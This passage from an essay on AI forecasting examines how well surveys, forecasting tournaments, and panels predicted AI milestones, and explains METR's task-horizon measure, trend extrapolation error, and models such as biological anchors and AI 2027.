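Zhang and colleagues also graded some early results. They counted two milestones met by the start of 2022, poker and Atari, while the 2016 answers had implied about four. The 2019 respondents had given the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being met by 2024, and DeepMind announced a system that met it five or six months after the survey. But Alexander and Levermore both marked what appears to be the same milestone as unmet in 2023.

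AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new people. Alexander had been impressed by the first panel, but the second changed his mind. By his grading, six milestones had come earlier than the first panel's median date and six later, and only Angry Birds had fallen outside the panel's 90% range.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Year met, as Alexander graded it |
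|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
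| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 panel's median date and none came later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. Some, such as poker, had already happened when the panel answered, and respondents may have assumed that they had misread the question. But the judges ruled that ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, met five new milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

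Alexander's explanation is that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. They might say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022 to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. If the problem is solved in 2022, the first answer is right and the second is six years too late. The evidence partly supports this. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. So the first panel's respectable score was probably partly luck.

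### Three years ahead: the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters might do better than AI researchers, since they are skilled at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other.

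By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three questions concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

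| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Mean** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it badly. The four questions were far from independent, because the same improvement in language models surprised people on all of them. The results therefore shift the odds towards the experts by less than the factor of about 65 that four independent questions would give.

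The experts' advantage may also have come partly from a general optimism about technology. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about clean energy, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected \$4.50, but it cost \$7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

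Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts did considerably better than a typical individual, and there is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored these baselines. Even so, someone who hires a single expert to forecast three years ahead should at least compare the forecast with an extension of the trend.

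### One year ahead

People forecast AI better at shorter lead times. Around the start of 2025, 421 readers of the AI Digest, which publishes explainers and surveys on AI, answered its request to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. They were mostly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

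| Question | Latest figure at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
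| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks. Every median forecast was more accurate than predicting "no change", though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where they predicted too high a score. They were almost exactly right on two of the others and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

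The forecasters did much worse on revenue, which came in at nearly twice their forecast, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about \$6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed it would grow by a factor of two to three a year, when it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only \$19.2 billion.

The record was mixed on questions about danger. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for model autonomy, and it raised both. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance. The Brier score for the three questions is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to each, though three questions are too few to judge the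 forecasters.

The AI Digest's readers were unusually bullish about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

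A reader pointed out that the problem set had only 15 items, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but different ones, so together they had solved three. Measured against that combined total, AI as a whole had gained two problems. This is a fair objection to the size of the jump, but progress expected to take five years still came within weeks.

The next check used METR's task horizon. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

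Todd, who sits on the panel, went through its forecasts again in October 2026 and found the same pattern. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, but by September it had reached 94%. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed \$100 billion in July.

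However, checking forecasts before the year ends is biased towards finding ones that were too low. The best score on a fixed test can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months early, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline in December. The margins here are too large for this bias to be the full explanation, but the share of LEAP forecasts that prove too low should fall once the year is over.

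Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, though 18 months is three times as long as they expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later at about 75%.

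### Why a good year says little about AGI

Success on these questions is not a good reason to trust someone's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. People with very different AGI dates often make the same forecast for next year. Suppose one person expects AGI by 2030 and another expects it after 2050. Both look at the same chart and give a 50% chance that the best FrontierMath score will reach 40% by December. If it does, we can't use the result to judge which of them is right about AGI, because both gave it the same chance.

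If the first had said 60% and the second 40%, a reader who started at 50% for the earlier date would move to 60%. That shift is useful, but real differences may be smaller. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

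Forecasters often disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. They differ a good deal over how much closer a rising benchmark score brings AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas an AI company's researchers work with millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. A system could beat the human baseline on RE-Bench and still be a poor replacement for the researchers, so annual forecasts of RE-Bench scores can't settle the disagreement.

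Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates people predicted for AI milestones and the dates they predicted for human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so identifying the most accurate forecasters doesn't tell us whose view of 2100 to believe. The institute will be able to repeat the comparison in 2030, when more questions come due. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

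Forecasters have consistently underestimated AI's capabilities, so it is reasonable, up to a point, to move capability forecasts earlier. But their errors on AI's effects don't all run in the same direction, so the same correction can't be applied to every AGI date. The AI Digest's readers underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they have been right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters of AI earned their reputation on technical progress, which follows smooth trends, and have a worse record on politics, economics and culture, which increasingly shape what happens. AGI dates that depend on investment, regulation or war are less reliable for the same reason.

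### AGI dates that move with the question

We can't yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but we can check whether people give the same date when asked more than once. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early poll, reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for "high-level machine intelligence". In several surveys since then, AI Impacts has asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and, as a separate question, when they could do so for every occupation.

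| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and its successors came out between the last two surveys, which gave respondents good reason to revise their forecasts. AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, which may explain some of the shift. Whatever the cause, a planner who relied on the 2022 date had to cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24 just one year later.

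Small changes in a question's wording also affect the answers. In 2016, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a median of 40 years away. Those asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years gave a median of 30%, though consistent answers would have put it at about 50%. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, with people who were asked to name a year giving earlier dates.

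Even careful forecasters can word their results misleadingly. LEAP's experts estimated what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid", and the average was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while seeing almost no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. After readers objected, the institute reworded the report behind *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

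The largest gap is between the dates for tasks and occupations, which were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts defined full automation as the point at which machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation too. On these definitions, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the later date is for something harder, because full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have read the question that way, although the survey's definition did not require deployment.

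Someone planning from the 2023 survey would have had 24 years to prepare if they used the answers to the "task" question, and 93 if they used the answers to the "occupation" question. Some respondents may have thought about benchmarks when they read "task" and about their colleagues' jobs when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason for the gap, most of them can't have had a settled date in mind. The LEAP panel's median of 2050 also applies to only one definition of AGI, and it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

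## Extrapolating AI trends, and why the error grows

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures something over several years, assumes that it will keep changing at the same rate, and calculates a future value. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat this method. But that test covered only three years, and people now use the method to forecast five or ten years ahead.

Many AI quantities have grown exponentially, doubling in a roughly fixed time. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the forecaster needs only a starting level and a slope. If the starting level is 20% too high, every later value will also be 20% too high, but an error in the slope compounds every year.

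### How METR measures the task horizon

The most often extrapolated AI trend is the task horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. They estimated that the length of task a leading model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend carried over to real software work, they wrote, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years.

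Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the current version works. It has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each answer. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tries the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

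$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. The number $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% task horizon is the value of $t$ for which $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$.

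A model's task horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model has a 50% task horizon of two hours and $\beta$ is 0.6 (both numbers are invented). An 80% success rate requires log-odds of $\log 4$, or 1.39, so the tasks have to be shorter by 1.39/0.6, or 2.3 doublings. The model's 80% task horizon is then about 24 minutes. Both figures are often misread as the time for which an AI can work unattended.

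Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's task horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. METR does not use release dates to estimate the task horizons, so its method does not assume the exponential growth it observed. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

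The length of tasks AI can complete may double steadily without their difficulty rising steadily. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but nobody will know whether difficulty rises sharply or barely at all between a week and a month until someone tests AI on enough tasks of that length.

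### What a different doubling time does

METR's estimates of the doubling time include 207 days for the trend since 2019 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. The table extends both trends from a task horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR includes when it fits its trend. In the table, a week means 40 working hours, a month 167 and a year 2,000.

| Lead time | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 89 days | Ratio |
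|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 |
| 2 years | 1.1 months | 2.4 years | 26 |
| 3 years | 3.7 months | 40 years | 130 |
| 5 years | 3.6 years | 11,900 years | 3,300 |

The faster trend doubles 4.10 times a year (365/89), and the slower one doubles 1.76 times. The difference is 2.34 doublings a year, so after $\tau$ years the ratio of the faster projection to the slower one is $2^{2.34\tau}$. This calculation shows how sensitive the projections are to the slope. It is not a forecast, and a task that would take a person 11,900 years may not be a meaningful concept.

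The disagreement looks smaller to someone who asks when AI will reach a given level. Going from 16 hours to a working year takes about seven doublings, which is 1.7 years on the fast trend and four years on the slow one. The two dates are a little over two years apart, whereas the forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2031 differ by a factor of 3,300.

Smaller changes in the slope also matter. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened the median doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because METR's new trend was faster than its old one and partly because the newest models had stayed on the fast trend. Over three years, a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5 makes the projected task horizon 5.5 times longer.

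Errors in the starting level affect the forecast much less. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put its historical error bars at a factor of about two in each direction. An error of that size is one doubling, so it shifts the date of any milestone by three to seven months, depending on the trend.

### How the error grows with lead time

How much should anyone expect an extrapolation to miss by? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for technology costs. They treated the logarithm of a cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

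$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. A shock moves the level permanently. If a breakthrough puts a technology a year ahead of its trend, the best guess is that it will stay a year ahead. Someone who fits a straight line usually assumes instead that the technology will fall back to the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

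The forecaster does not know $\mu$, so they estimate it as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, written $\hat{\mu}$, and extend it for $\tau$ years. The error is then

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The sum contains the shocks that have yet to happen. There are $\tau$ of them, each with variance $K^2$, so together they contribute $K^2\tau$. The other term comes from misjudging the slope. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying an error by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$, so this term contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Adding the two gives

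$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The forecaster also has to estimate $K$. If they divide the squared error by their estimate of $K^2$, the expected result is $(m-1)/(m-3)$ times $\tau + \tau^2/m$. The factor $(m-1)/(m-3)$ is 2 with five years of data and 1.15 with sixteen.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and dozens of chemicals. From each past year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula fitted well. With this correction and 33 years of data, they gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost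 more in 2030 than in 2013. If the shocks were independent, the same data would give a chance of only about 1%.

These results may make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies to leave out. The data are also about costs, which are easier to define than AI capabilities. The technologies that improved fastest tended to have the largest shocks, which suggests larger errors when forecasting a quantity that may be growing 17-fold a year.

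Wright's law, an old idea, relates a product's cost to something thought to drive improvement, the amount manufacturers have made so far. The usual method relates cost to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

The next table applies the simple formula with independent shocks and an invented $K$ of 0.5, which means that a typical yearly shock multiplies or divides the level by about 1.65. The typical error is one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts would miss by more.

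| Lead time | Typical error, 7 years of data | Share of variance due to the slope | Typical error, 2 years of data | Share of variance due to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | ×1.7 | 13% | ×1.8 | 33% |
| 2 years | ×2.2 | 22% | ×2.7 | 50% |
| 3 years | ×2.8 | 30% | ×3.9 | 60% |
| 5 years | ×4.3 | 42% | ×8.1 | 71% |
| 7 years | ×6.5 | 50% | ×17 | 78% |

When the record is short, uncertainty about the trend's slope soon accounts for most of the forecast error. Published uncertainty bands often leave out some of the error. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI and the software business, extends METR's trend and calculates uncertainty bands by redrawing the sample of models 10,000 times. The bands reflect variation among the models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks, a limitation stated in the paper. The projected dates also hold only if the fitted trend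 continues.

### Extending a trend as far forward as it reaches back

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, uses the rule of thumb that a trend may be extended as far forward as it reaches back. The formula gives the rule some support. When $\tau = m$, uncertainty about the slope adds as much variance as the new shocks, and beyond that point it adds more.

But nothing special happens to the error at that point, and the rule does not limit its size. When $\tau = m$, the standard deviation is $K\sqrt{2m}$, which rises with the length of the record. If $K$ is 0.5, a two-year trend extended for two years typically misses by a factor of 2.7, and a thirty-year trend extended for thirty years by a factor of about 48. Someone who needs an answer within a factor of three can extend a two-year trend for about two years, which is as far as the rule allows, but can extend a seven-year trend for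 only about three.

The rule also gives two answers for the task horizon. The trend since 2019 had about seven years behind it in 2026, so it would reach 2033. The trend since 2024 would reach only 2028. Extending the faster trend to 2033 is a mistake, because it combines the 89-day doubling time of the short trend with the seven-year reach of the long one.

Forecasters have to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they lengthened the record from four years to sixteen, which favours the long-run trend as long as the underlying rate has not changed. The first test in 2026 favoured the recent trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% task horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up,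 and put her 80th percentile at 40. METR soon estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecasts were much too conservative. This is evidence for the faster rate in 2026, but it is little evidence of whether that rate can last until 2030.

### What breaks a trend

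The formula assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones. It already accounts for ordinary breaks in a trend, because some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied changed course and the errors they measured include those breaks. Several things could cause larger breaks in AI trends.

The first is the supply of money, electricity and chips. AI progress has depended on companies buying more computing power every year, and spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. Suppose that a training run costs \$5 billion and the cost triples every year (again, invented figures). After five years a run costs more than \$1 trillion, and after seven about \$11 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, however much money is available. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls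 ignoring such limits the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the mistake of assuming that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will keep doing so until it leaves for college.

Marcus is right that the doublings must end, but his comparison with a baby's growth doesn't help predict when. We know how babies grow because there have been billions of them, and AI has no such record. Even a slowdown can make a projection badly wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, includes a path on which growth in the task horizon slows to its older seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026. If the 89-day doubling time lasted one more year and then reverted to 207 days, a three-year projection that ignored the change would be 26 times too high.

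AI that helps with AI research would instead speed up the trend. If the first doubling takes 120 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 120/(1 − 0.9), or 1,200 days. A steady 120-day doubling time would produce only ten in that period. Real limits would stop the growth long before it became infinite, but even a small amount of feedback can make a forecast based on a steady trend far too slow.

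There are signs that this has started. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's help, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The change at OpenAI looks much smaller. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of 14 for the industry since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT makes this comparison in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), though the two figures cover different periods and sets of models.

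Companies or governments might also slow AI development on purpose. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. On the 89-day trend, a complete six-month halt would mean about two fewer doublings, leaving the task horizon at a quarter of its projected length. If progress then resumed at the old rate, the gap would stay at a factor of four, but a lasting change in the rate would widen it every year. Past data are a poor guide to the chance of a halt because the decision depends partly on how alarming the trend looks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart helped to build support for a slowdown, so publishing a steep projection may make the projected progress less likely.

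Sometimes the tests used to measure a trend become unreliable before the trend itself breaks. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the 95% confidence interval around its estimated time horizon of 12 hours ran from about 5 hours to 66. The two ends are more than three and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at a doubling every four months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. That uncertainty also weakens the evidence from Cotra's forecast.

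METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Some analysts continued the trend by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into task horizons, using the rough rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd used this method to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate may be right, but it extrapolates the relationship between the two measures into a range where METR's tasks could no longer check it.

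### Do benchmark trends carry over to real research?

A trend can continue as projected and still mislead people who use it to forecast something else. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argued that this has happened with the task horizon. OpenAI and Google had published success rates for their AI agents on internal research tasks, by how long each task would take a person. Naam calculated that the agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

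Estimates based on the capabilities index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

Benchmark tasks are easier than real ones. METR, for example, needs tasks that a program can score, which excludes most work that calls for judgement. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of other differences from real work: the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely penalise mistakes. The task horizon can also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, though about the same for mathematics.

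AI performance is similarly uneven across research tasks within OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single task length for "AI research" averages over both kinds of task.

But Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and he accepts that a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such a specialist, that could explain a factor of ten, leaving a threefold or fourfold gap. His benchmark figures are also partly extrapolated. His ratios imply 80% task horizons of about nine hours and six hours, whereas METR had published 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos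 in May. Using that figure, the gap with OpenAI is about twelvefold. The gap would be larger if METR had measured the newer models that OpenAI was using by October.

The claim that the gap is widening matters more. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real research would run five doublings behind the benchmark, which is 15 months on the fast trend and almost three years on the slow one. A widening gap would mean that real research was progressing more slowly than the benchmark, so no fixed delay could correct for the difference.

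OpenAI's data on longer tasks don't fit that claim very well. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two March figures gives 35% success on tasks of about 1.6 hours. By October the agents reached 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, nearly two doublings longer, which implies a doubling time of roughly four months. That is about as fast as the benchmark trend, though the calculation is a rough one from four numbers, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Naam could still be right about 80% success if agents have improved more at long tasks, which they often fail, than at doing short ones reliably. Reliability may be the better measure for a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

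METR has meanwhile tried to improve its measure of AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on November 20, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but AI did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This supports Naam's view that a trend in checkable tasks is not a trend in research as a whole. However, his evidence of a widening gap covers only June to October, and by Kokotajlo's rule a four-month trend can be extended no further than February 2027.

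## Models of AI timelines, and what their revisions show

A causal model represents the causes of a trend, so unlike a trend line, it can represent changes in the trend's rate. If AI improves because companies buy more chips and researchers find better algorithms, a model of those inputs will predict slower progress when spending slows and faster progress when AI starts helping the researchers. A model that got such changes right would be reliable further ahead than a trend line.

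But the model also needs more numbers than a line does, and small errors in them can reverse the result. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability makes researchers 20% faster, while the next doubling takes 10% more work because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling then takes 92% as long as the last (1.1/1.2), and progress accelerates. If researchers instead become 10% faster and the work grows by 20%, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, and progress slows down. The eleventh doubling takes 0.42 times as long as the first if progress is accelerating, and 2.4 times as long if it is slowing.

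### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model while at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her first input was the computing power needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so she estimated it from biology. A human brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second, and thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so one person's learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations. Evolution took about $10^{41}$, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Her other estimates included several for training an artificial neural network roughly comparable to the brain. The remaining inputs were the falling price of computing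 power, the improving efficiency of algorithms, and growth in the largest training budget. All the inputs together gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

The lowest and highest of these anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude. If the computing power a company could afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every four years (an invented rate), it would take 68 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. The forecast date therefore depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each anchor, which was a matter of judgment.

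In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 to 35%. She did so partly because she was now using a lower threshold, AI that could automate AI research, and partly because she thought AI might need less training on very long tasks. Neither reason came from a better measurement of brains or evolution. Her original model also assumed that algorithms would improve at a set rate, regardless of how much AI could contribute to AI research.

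### The first AI 2027 model and its critic

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model that did include such feedback. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's task horizon until the horizon was long enough for that job. In many of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

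In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that this accelerating curve largely determines the answer. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the target is a task horizon of one working month, the curve reaches the target in 28 months from a starting point of 15 minutes, and in 39 months from one second. Lowering the starting point by a factor of 900 adds only 11 months, whereas with a steady doubling time it would add 44. The curve reaches every target within 45 months, however low the starting point.

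titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, that the model's assumptions about how much AI was already speeding up research made little sense when run backwards, and that the code did not always match the written description. He didn't object to rough models as such, but to presenting one as rigorous research that people might use to plan their lives.

Eli Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted several of the corrections and revised the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so the doublings should get easier. He also argued that people who reject rough models still have to act on some guess about timing, and that doing nothing amounts to guessing a late date.

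His first argument supports some acceleration, but we can't use it to determine whether each doubling should take 10% or 2% less time than the last. At 2%, the time limit in the example would be 225 months instead of 45.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025 the authors, now working as the AI Futures Project, replaced the model. The new one put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, largely because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

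The AI Futures Model begins with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that trains with ten times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

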